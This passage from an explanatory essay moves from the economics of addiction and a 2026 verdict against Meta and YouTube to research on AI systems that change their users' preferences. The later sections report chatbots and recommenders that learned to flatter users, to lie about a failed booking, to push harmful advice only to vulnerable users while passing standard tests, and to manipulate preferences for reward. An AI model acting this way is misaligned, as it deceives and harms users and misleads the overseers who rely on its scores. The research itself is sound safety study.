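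The addict knows he has this problem and tries to manage it. Suppose an evening out is worth 10 to him and a relapse is worth −30. If the chance that something triggers a relapse is 20%, the evening is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average, so he goes out. If further drug use raises the chance to 40%, the evening is worth −2 on average, so he stays home.

A seller can harm the addict by surrounding him with cues. If posters in the street raised the chance of a relapse from 20% to 40%, he would lose an evening worth 4 without buying anything. A tax may discourage people from starting, since they make that decision in the cold state. But it does little to prevent relapses, because someone in the hot state isn't weighing the price, and the tax makes each relapse more expensive. Restricting advertisements and helping people get treatment are better suited to the problem.

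It is hard to tell which choices are mistakes. A man who lights a cigarette after smelling smoke may be in a hot state, or he may just have remembered how much he likes smoking. His purchases would look the same either way, so applying the model requires evidence from outside economics.

### What cigarette prices show

The usual test of Becker and Murphy's model is whether people smoke less this year if cigarettes will cost more next year. A rational addict would cut back now because he expects to smoke less next year and wants a weaker habit by then, while someone who ignores the future would not. In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman applied this test to American states from 1955 to 1985 and found that smoking fell before prices rose.

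Evidence also supported other predictions of the model. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that more heavily addicted people respond more to prices in the long run, and that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that the average American smoked 34% less because of the health information published in the eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. Smokers evidently cared about illnesses that were decades away, though this doesn't show that they gave those illnesses full weight.

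Gruber and Köszegi found serious problems with the usual test. Smokers could rarely have known about price rises a year ahead, since legislators passed only 8 of the 160 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. The data recorded deliveries by wholesalers, which can rise before a tax increase because people stock up. States where smoking was falling may also have raised prices over the same period for other reasons. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, the result reversed, and people appeared to smoke more in the year before a tax rise.

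In 2004, the economists Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard test to milk and found that milk looked addictive. Prices and consumption often change slowly from year to year, and the test can mistake this for addiction.

Gruber and Köszegi designed a better test using tax increases that states had passed but not yet put into effect. Cigarette sales rose in the meantime. In California, which raised its tax from 10 to 35 cents in January 1989, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6.

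To measure smoking itself, Gruber and Köszegi used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which stated how much each mother smoked. When a state passed a tax that would raise the price of cigarettes by 10%, these women smoked between 1.5% and 1.8% less before it took effect. The mothers are not typical smokers, and some may have become less willing to admit to smoking once the tax was in the news. But the result held up when Gruber and Köszegi allowed for state trends, while the earlier result did not.

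This is good evidence that these smokers looked ahead, but it doesn't support Becker and Murphy's model over Gruber and Köszegi's. A smoker with present bias also cuts down before a price rise, and the data weren't precise enough to distinguish the two models. The case for a higher tax therefore depends on other evidence for present bias, such as the broken plans of the high-school smokers.

### Phones and social media

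People may form habits around apps and use them more than they would like. Economists tested both possibilities in a randomised experiment on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which participants had described as especially tempting.

To test for habits, the researchers paid some participants to use the apps less for a limited time. These participants still used the apps less after the payments stopped, as we would expect if use adds to a stock like Becker and Murphy's. To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set limits on their own future screen time. Those given this option cut their use substantially, although people without self-control problems would have little reason to limit themselves. Participants seemed only partly aware of their habits and self-control problems.

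The experiment supports some version of Gruber and Köszegi's model for phones. It also suggests that people spend some time on these apps that they had hoped to spend on something else. It doesn't show that the apps damage anyone's health, or that users would be better off without them.

Users without self-control problems may also regret an app if they use it because others do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram. On average, students wanted money to leave on their own, but would pay to have themselves and other students leave together.

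These answers are consistent. Suppose everyone else uses an app. Compared with a world where nobody uses it, a student is 2 worse off if she joins and 5 worse off if she stays away, because she misses the invitations and the jokes. She joins, and she would have to be paid at least 3 to quit by herself, so a conventional estimate puts the app's value to her at 3. But she would pay up to 2 for everyone to quit. A perfectly rational user with no addiction can be stuck this way, and none of the four models can explain it, because each describes one person at a time.

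A limit on her own screen time wouldn't help this student, because she would still miss what her friends were doing. She needs something that gets them to leave too, such as a rule for the whole university. A personal limit may be enough for someone whose only problem is that they can't put the phone down.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In 2026 a jury considered whether Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had harmed a user by making their products addictive. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley. She said that she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that compulsive use had contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, but they settled before the trial.

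American law generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on the apps' design, including endless feeds and autoplaying videos. The companies replied that her family history and her difficulties at home and at school had contributed more to her problems, and that she had turned to their platforms to cope. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. One former therapist testified that social media was closely tied to her sense of self.

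On 25 March the jury found both companies liable. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury decided that they had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, had known their products could harm minors, and had not adequately warned users. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It added $3 million in punitive damages because it found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

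Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would also appeal (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The case could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, including some by school districts and state attorneys general. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state laws against child exploitation. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

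The Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to one person. It didn't have to estimate how social media affects the average teenager or decide whether Instagram meets any economist's definition of addiction. The experiments on phones and social media measured how much people used the apps and what they would pay to change that. They neither confirm nor contradict the verdict, because they didn't measure whether endless feeds cause depression in children.

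All four models can explain how a failure to warn harms users. Even Becker and Murphy's rational addict plans badly if someone hides the harm a habit will do him later. The finding about design is harder to fit into their model, because a well-informed planner would use an endless feed only as much as was good for her. In the other three models, the feed could harm her even if she knew all the risks. Becker and Murphy's model also assumes that users can foresee where a habit will lead, which a six-year-old is unlikely to be able to do.

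## Why an AI system may gain by changing its user's preferences

A tobacco company that gives away free samples is trying to change what people want. Training can lead an AI system to change what its users want even if no one intended it to.

Suppose developers train a news app to predict which article each reader will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that such an app can become more accurate by making better predictions or by showing readers articles that make their clicks easier to predict. The developers want only better predictions, but both methods raise the app's accuracy score. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores, and that may include recommendations that changed the readers, even if the developers never told the app to change anyone.

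A system scored on its user's satisfaction can still gain by changing what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing people's worries about their health raised satisfaction more than encouraging them to eat properly. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she made the original request.

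### A reward function that changes

Developers often describe this kind of training problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the action affects the next state of the world, and a reward function scores the step. The goal is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The same reward function applies at every step, which suits a computer game, but when it represents a person's preferences, it assumes that those preferences never change.

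Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the reward function R_θ depends on the user's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the system's actions. Those actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. Each version of the user can score any step, including steps taken when she was in a different state, so the developers have to decide which version's scores to add up.

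For example, suppose an app makes ten recommendations to a reader who values articles at 1 and clickbait at 0. After her first piece of clickbait, she permanently values clickbait at 3 and articles at 0. The totals depend on which of her preferences we use:

| Judged by | All clickbait | All articles |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants at each moment | 27 | 10 |
| What she wanted at the start | 0 | 10 |
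| What she wants at the end | 30 | 10 |

The 27 comes from one piece of clickbait that she doesn't value and nine that she values at 3. If the app is scored by her preferences at each moment, it does best by showing her clickbait straight away, because each round of articles beforehand would add 1 to the score but replace a round worth 3. If the score uses her final preferences, the app gains by changing her preferences even when there is only one round, because she will value the clickbait at 3 afterwards.

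Comparing 27 with 10 assumes that a point means the same to her before and after the change. Expected-utility theory gives no basis for assuming this, or for comparing two travellers. If we rescaled her later preferences so that clickbait was worth 0.5, they would still rank everything the same way, but showing only clickbait would score 4.5, so the app would show articles. In practice, the scale comes from clicks or ratings, and a click may not reflect the same benefit to her before and after the change.

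The assumption can even lead to a result that no version of the user wants. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in his normal state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once the system has influenced him, he scores both 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. He returns to normal whenever the system leaves him alone. Both versions of him would rather the system never influenced him, but a system that maximises his moment-to-moment scores influences him in every round except the last.

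A person who strongly objected to a change might not be able to prevent it by giving it a very low score. If his later self could also adjust his scores, he would raise them to justify the change, and the two could keep exaggerating their scores to outweigh each other. Voters can misreport their preferences in the same way, but here both voters are the same person at different times.

### Which preferences should count

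Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give such a system. The table shows what each would do with the ten-round reader, if doing nothing means showing her articles:

| Objective | Which preferences judge each round | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at that moment | Clickbait |
| Final | Hers at the end | Clickbait |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Articles |
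| Natural shifts | Those she would have had by then without the system | Articles |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at that moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Articles |
| Myopic | Hers at that moment, ignoring all later rounds | Articles |
| Privileged | One set that the developers choose | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may prefer that the system had done nothing | Articles |

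Suppose a music app has a listener who values pop at 1 and jazz at 0. After hearing one jazz record, she permanently values jazz at 3 and pop at 0. Many people would be glad to discover jazz like this. But the numbers are the same as in the clickbait example, so every objective that protects the reader from clickbait also prevents the listener from discovering jazz. Under the real-time and final objectives, she discovers jazz, but the reader also gets clickbait. Developers can use the privileged objective to treat the two cases differently, but only if they decide for themselves to count the jazz lover's judgement and not the clickbait lover's.

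Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two cases. An app could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI personal trainer could nudge a tired woman into exercising. Each person would object to the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards, and the two cases have identical scores. Someone might want to protect the man and nudge the woman, though she may have good reason to want to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model may leave out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that developers could get all the relevant information from users in practice.

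The objectives that lead the system to show the reader articles have other problems. An objective based on someone's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If a therapy chatbot learns what a client approves of while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later might not help, because by then the chatbot may have kept him from changing his mind.

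An AI assistant scored by its user's initial preferences can also change him in a way that makes him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue this ambition unless his assistant motivates him, and once he is a poet he will hate it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one. The natural-shifts objective leads to the same result, because without the assistant he would still want to be a poet.

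Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids this. It first rules out any policy that some version of the user would consider worse than having no system, then any that could be improved for one version without making another worse off. It can allow some changes. Someone who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher may think either would be better than staying undecided. If the future cook and the future teacher agree, the assistant may encourage either career. But any version of the user can veto a change, and the listener who values jazz at 0 would veto the jazz. In many of the paper's examples, the objective only allows the system to do nothing.

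Current training methods roughly match some of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over many steps come closest to the real-time objective, since people click according to what they want at the time. A model trained on preferences that developers recorded only at the start comes closest to the initial objective. RLHF for language models partly resembles the final objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. It also resembles the myopic objective if each response is scored separately. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, since real training data mix the judgements of many people in different states of mind.

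### When the system only misreads its users

A platform can serve people badly even if their preferences never change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform tries to make users happy rather than to make money from them, but it mistakenly treats longer visits as a sign of happier users.

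Each user has a thoughtful side, whose preferences count as her real ones, and an impulsive side that sometimes takes over. An item gives her thoughtful side a value of v on average, and looking at it uses up time worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that her thoughtful side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but each item has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side, which then goes straight to the next one. Her expected benefit from a visit is

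(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected number of items she looks at is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted to see, and the second covers those she looked at only because she was hooked. If the expected benefit is negative, her thoughtful side decides not to visit.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The platform experiments with content that is more and more likely to hook her:

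| Chance that an item hooks her | Items per visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | She stays away | 0 |

The platform sees visits getting longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. But longer visits can also mean better content. If the platform had kept p at 0 and held her thoughtful side's interest for an average of 15 items, she would have gained 7.5. The platform can't distinguish this case from the one that gives her nothing by looking only at the length of her visits.

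Content that hooks people isn't always bad for them. Suppose it is also a little more enjoyable, so that v rises steadily from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 1.9 as p approaches 1. Her benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. The platform should make its content somewhat more compelling and then stop, but its engagement figures keep improving long after that point.

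Better information about users helps when a system misreads their preferences, but not when it changes them. Kleinberg's platform could learn a lot by asking users whether their visits had been worthwhile. The app in the ten-round example already has perfect information about what its user wants. If it asked her afterwards whether she was happy with the clickbait, she would truthfully say yes.

Kleinberg and colleagues also note that their model omits a part of addiction that Becker and Murphy's theory includes, the effect of past use on how much a person enjoys an item. A real feed could both be wrong about what its users want and change what they want, and either could produce the same rise in engagement.

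### Early simulations

Several research groups have used simulations to test whether training leads systems to change their users. Krueger and colleagues studied systems whose developers try to prevent this by rewarding only immediate results. They call an incentive hidden if a system could score higher by responding to it but its training method doesn't lead it to do so. They were concerned that a harmless-looking change to the training method could lead the system to start responding to the incentive.

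They tested this with a simple game in which an agent either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns it an extra half point immediately but costs it a full point in the next round. An agent trained to count only the present round should therefore defect, and agents trained in an ordinary way nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that had cooperated tended to have higher scores when agents were chosen for copying, so the selection favoured looking ahead, although each agent's own training ignored the future.

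Even without this extra selection, the Q-learning algorithm kept cooperating in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so its cooperative actions mostly followed earlier cooperation. It then attributed the good results of the earlier cooperation to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Seeing an article at the top of the page made simulated users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate faster, but the users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't learn to exploit the incentive.

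The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent between copies of the environment, so that any changes one agent makes benefit a different agent. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh studied recommenders that plan ahead. They used causal diagrams to show how such a system could raise its score by changing the user, which they called user tampering. In a simulation, a standard Q-learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that shifted simulated users' preferences. They also argued that remedies for similar kinds of tampering would not work against user tampering.

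*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposed a way to measure and prevent such changes, also using simulated users. The method inferred people's preferences from their past behaviour and learned how those preferences changed, so that developers could compare the changes under a recommender with those that would have happened without it.

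In all these simulations, recommendations could change users because the researchers had programmed in that effect, as Krueger and colleagues say explicitly about theirs. The results are good evidence that training can find an opportunity to gain by changing users if there is one, but they can't show how easily a feed changes real people.

### Shorter horizons

One remedy is to shorten the horizon, the number of future steps that count towards the system's score. The ten-round reader is hard to protect this way, because changing her raises the app's total score within two rounds. But suppose it took 20 pieces of clickbait to change her. Over H rounds, the app would score 3(H − 20) by changing her and H by showing articles, so it would change her only if H were more than 30.

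Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a user with two possible sets of preferences, in a world without randomness where the change is permanent. If the system can get more reward per round on average after the change than it ever could before, changing the user becomes the best plan once the horizon is long enough. The gains keep adding up and eventually exceed any reward lost at first.

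A short horizon also makes some harmful influence more attractive. Imagine another reader who values clickbait at 2 and articles at 1. After one piece of clickbait, she loses all trust in the app and values everything at 0. An app that counts only the next click shows her clickbait immediately, whereas one that counts ten rounds waits until the last. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could make it worthwhile to get users addicted, since that may take many steps.

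Short horizons also discourage good influence that takes time. A tutoring system that ignores everything after the current exercise has no reason to teach a difficult idea that will help the student next month.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, but based each choice on how long it predicted the video would keep the user watching over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it learns the same policy as a system that plans ahead. Real platforms don't fully meet these conditions, because their predictions contain errors and they often rearrange the results to add variety. But a developer who thinks a system has a horizon of one step may still be wrong.

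### Penalties and path-specific objectives

Developers can instead subtract points whenever the system changes a user's preferences. In the ten-round example, a penalty of more than 17 would make articles the better choice. Over 100 rounds, clickbait would earn 297 and articles 100, so the penalty would have to be more than 197. A fixed penalty that works in a short test may therefore fail once people use the system for years. Forbidding all change avoids this problem, but it also rules out harmless changes, such as a user coming to like jazz through the system's recommendations.

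A penalty for any change in preferences could discourage a system from telling people the truth. If a reader stops clicking on articles about a diet because one showed her that it doesn't work, her wish to be healthy hasn't changed, but the system may record a change in what she likes. To avoid this, developers would have to separate her beliefs from her preferences, which Carroll and colleagues consider very hard to do from feedback alone.

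A better penalty would apply only to changes that the system causes, since people's tastes also change by themselves. Identifying those changes requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use what would happen if the system did nothing, but a recommender always has to show something. Its developers could compare it with a feed that shows the newest posts, the most popular posts or random ones, but each would lead to different preferences. The same problem came up in telling threats from offers, since whether a proposal counts as a threat also depends on what would otherwise have happened.

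A recommendation can affect future clicks directly, by offering something the reader already likes, or indirectly, by changing what she likes. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar and others proposed a different approach, called path-specific objectives, in which developers leave the indirect effect out of the score. The ten-round app would then score every recommendation by the preferences the reader would have had without it. Clickbait would score nothing, and the app would get no reward for changing her preferences.

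This removes the system's incentive to change people's preferences without giving it one to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues think this is often preferable, because a system rewarded for preserving preferences might hinder changes prompted by good arguments or evidence.

But the system can still change people by accident. Suppose the reader had valued clickbait at 1.1 to begin with. By those preferences, ten pieces of clickbait score 11 and ten articles score 10, so the app shows clickbait and permanently destroys her interest in articles to gain one point. Path-specific objectives are safest when such side effects are unlikely to do much harm. Carroll and colleagues report that Farquhar's simulated recommender did not meet that condition. The method also needs an estimate of what the reader's preferences would have been without the system, so it depends on a baseline, just as a penalty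 does.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people in a social network who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. It calculates how different policies affect their opinions and satisfaction in the short and long term.

In the version where 20 pieces of clickbait change the reader, she could protect herself by ignoring every second piece. The change would then take 40 rounds, and the app would gain from it only over more than 60 rounds, instead of more than 30. She wouldn't need the developers' cooperation, but she would have to recognise clickbait and realise that it was changing her. If she couldn't tell it apart from the articles, she would miss half of those too. And if the app did change her, she would have no reason to go on ignoring clickbait.

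## Evidence that AI systems influence what people want

A record of a commuter's journeys can look the same whether a travel app changed her beliefs, her behaviour or her preferences. For example, a commuter who has always cycled to work might start taking the bus after installing the app. If the app warned her about roadworks on her cycle route, it changed her beliefs, and she will probably cycle again when the roadworks end. If it listed the bus first and she tapped the first option without thinking, it changed only her behaviour. It changed her preferences only if she now likes the bus better and would choose it knowing all the facts and seeing the options in any order.

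To test real people instead of simulated ones, researchers would ideally ask them what they want, randomly assign some of them to use a system, and ask everyone again, preferably months later. The people who didn't use the system would provide the baseline.

### Four features of manipulation

Preferences can change without manipulation. A listener who discovers jazz through a music app may know exactly why the app played it and be glad that it did. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on. They focus mainly on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it.

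- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its score in training. Researchers can look for one with causal diagrams, as Evans and Kasirzadeh did for recommenders.
- **Intent.** A system intends to influence someone if we can understand it as planning how the influence will serve its objective. This doesn't require it to have a mind. One proposed test is whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects.
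- **Covertness.** Influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask them, but people may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say that it influenced them.
- **Harm.** On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it, so measuring harm requires a baseline.

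A system can have some of these features without the others. It may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to act on it, and a language model with no such incentive may still manipulate people because it imitates manipulative text from the internet. Covert influence may also do good. Changing the default on an organ-donor form can greatly increase registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone, though some would object that this bypasses people's judgement.

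If manipulation means influence that is covert or bypasses judgement, we can't establish it just by showing that a system has an incentive to manipulate people or that its influence harms them. An incentive helps explain why a system might manipulate people, and harm affects how much we should worry if it does.

### Social media feeds

Many feeds rank posts by predicting what each user will engage with. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the algorithm chose what users said they wanted to see.

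Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, using a browser extension, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Users then rated both sets in a random order, saying how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06), but its political tweets lower (by 0.18).

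Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. The algorithm's choices seem to have reflected what users did rather than what they said they wanted, at least in politics.

Using stated preferences instead also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user by whether the user wanted more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards the user's opponents as before. A platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so it might be able to find civil ones from both sides.

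These results don't show a preference shift, because the researchers surveyed reactions to tweets at one point in time. Users said they felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm chose, by 0.17 standard deviations, but that feeling may not have lasted. A separate experiment tested the effects of the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant change in users' hostility towards the other side.

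The longer trial is also limited, because an algorithm may change what everyone posts, and assigning a few users a different feed doesn't undo that. A chronological feed also reflects the algorithm's influence, since people often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. But it is easy to blame an algorithm for tastes people already have. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many commentators had earlier blamed its recommendations.

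### Training chatbots on users' ratings

Chatbot developers can collect ratings from users as well as from paid raters. User ratings are free and may help developers fit answers to each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could go wrong when models are trained on such ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

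In one setting, a user asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. In another setting, users tempted by drugs or violence gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

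Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers next made most of the simulated users reward good advice. Even when only 2% still rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues in their background and gave harmful advice only to them. A developer could easily miss this, because the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

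Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting, the chatbot trained with this filter stopped lying about the booking and more often talked users out of making one, which is harder to detect.

This experiment is informative about incentives, because the researchers built one in and the model learned to act on it. Intent is harder to establish. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning in private, it usually justified harmful advice on the grounds that it was good for the user, and quite often considered deceiving the user on the same grounds. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

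The results don't show a preference shift either. The chatbot exploited what the simulated users already rewarded, and in some settings it persuaded them to do things they were unsure about, such as trying cigarettes. The models are also small and old by now. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the Llama model. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable, so it didn't make the harmful behaviour noticeably worse than training over one or two. The experiment therefore didn't confirm the prediction that longer horizons increase the incentive to manipulate.

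### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI found a related problem in a chatbot with real users. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, and on the 28th it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

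In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, it said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

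The programmer Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the update combined the ratings with changes to memory and to how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that the combination may have caused the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after positive results from A/B tests, in which different users try different versions.

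This account comes from OpenAI itself, and it isn't a controlled experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. But OpenAI had little reason to invent a mistake in its own training, so the case is good evidence that real users can reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. It provides little evidence about whether the update made users want more flattery, since they may have liked it all along and had the update for only a few days.

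### Signs of influence in real conversations

Anthropic later looked for harmful influence in ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns.

The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to believe something false, make a value judgement that isn't authentically their own, or act against their values. The second is the closest to a manipulated preference. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who repeatedly asks whether her partner is a bad person, and accepts every verdict, may be replacing her own values with the chatbot's,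 or she may have agreed with it from the start.

Conversations with severe potential were rare. The most common type, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of all conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

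Sharma and colleagues found no cases in that week's conversations of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. This null result is weak evidence, because their method depended on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might see nothing to complain about. The method could also miss false beliefs and regretted actions, so the researchers think the true rates are probably higher.

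Users often liked the riskier conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were lower than average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, which suggests that this sample included a few cases of the kind missing from the other sample.

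Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise might be due to new versions of Claude, but different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

A further test gave less cause for concern. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and used a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each. Selecting responses this way did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

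Anthropic's employees were studying their own product, so they had data that outsiders can't get but also an interest in the result. They published their classification instructions so that others could repeat the analysis on other chatbots. The classifiers were fairly rough, since the team judged them by whether their ratings came within one severity level of a human rater's. The researchers saw each conversation separately and had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how anyone's wants had changed over time.

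### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by adjusting the model's internal activity, a technique known as steering. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

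On 100-point scales, the warmer and colder versions differed as follows:

| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 |
| How likeable the AI was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
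| Belief that AI systems are conscious | +4.9 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants also felt less understood over the month, especially by the warm versions. Yet they became sadder about the conversations ending, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which means enjoying it, and wanting it, which means being driven to seek it out. The two usually go together, but an addict can crave a drug he no longer enjoys. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants became sadder about conversations with an AI ending while liking the AI less. The researchers estimate that this happened to one extra person for every 23 who talked to a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. The estimate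 rose to one extra person for every 11 when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

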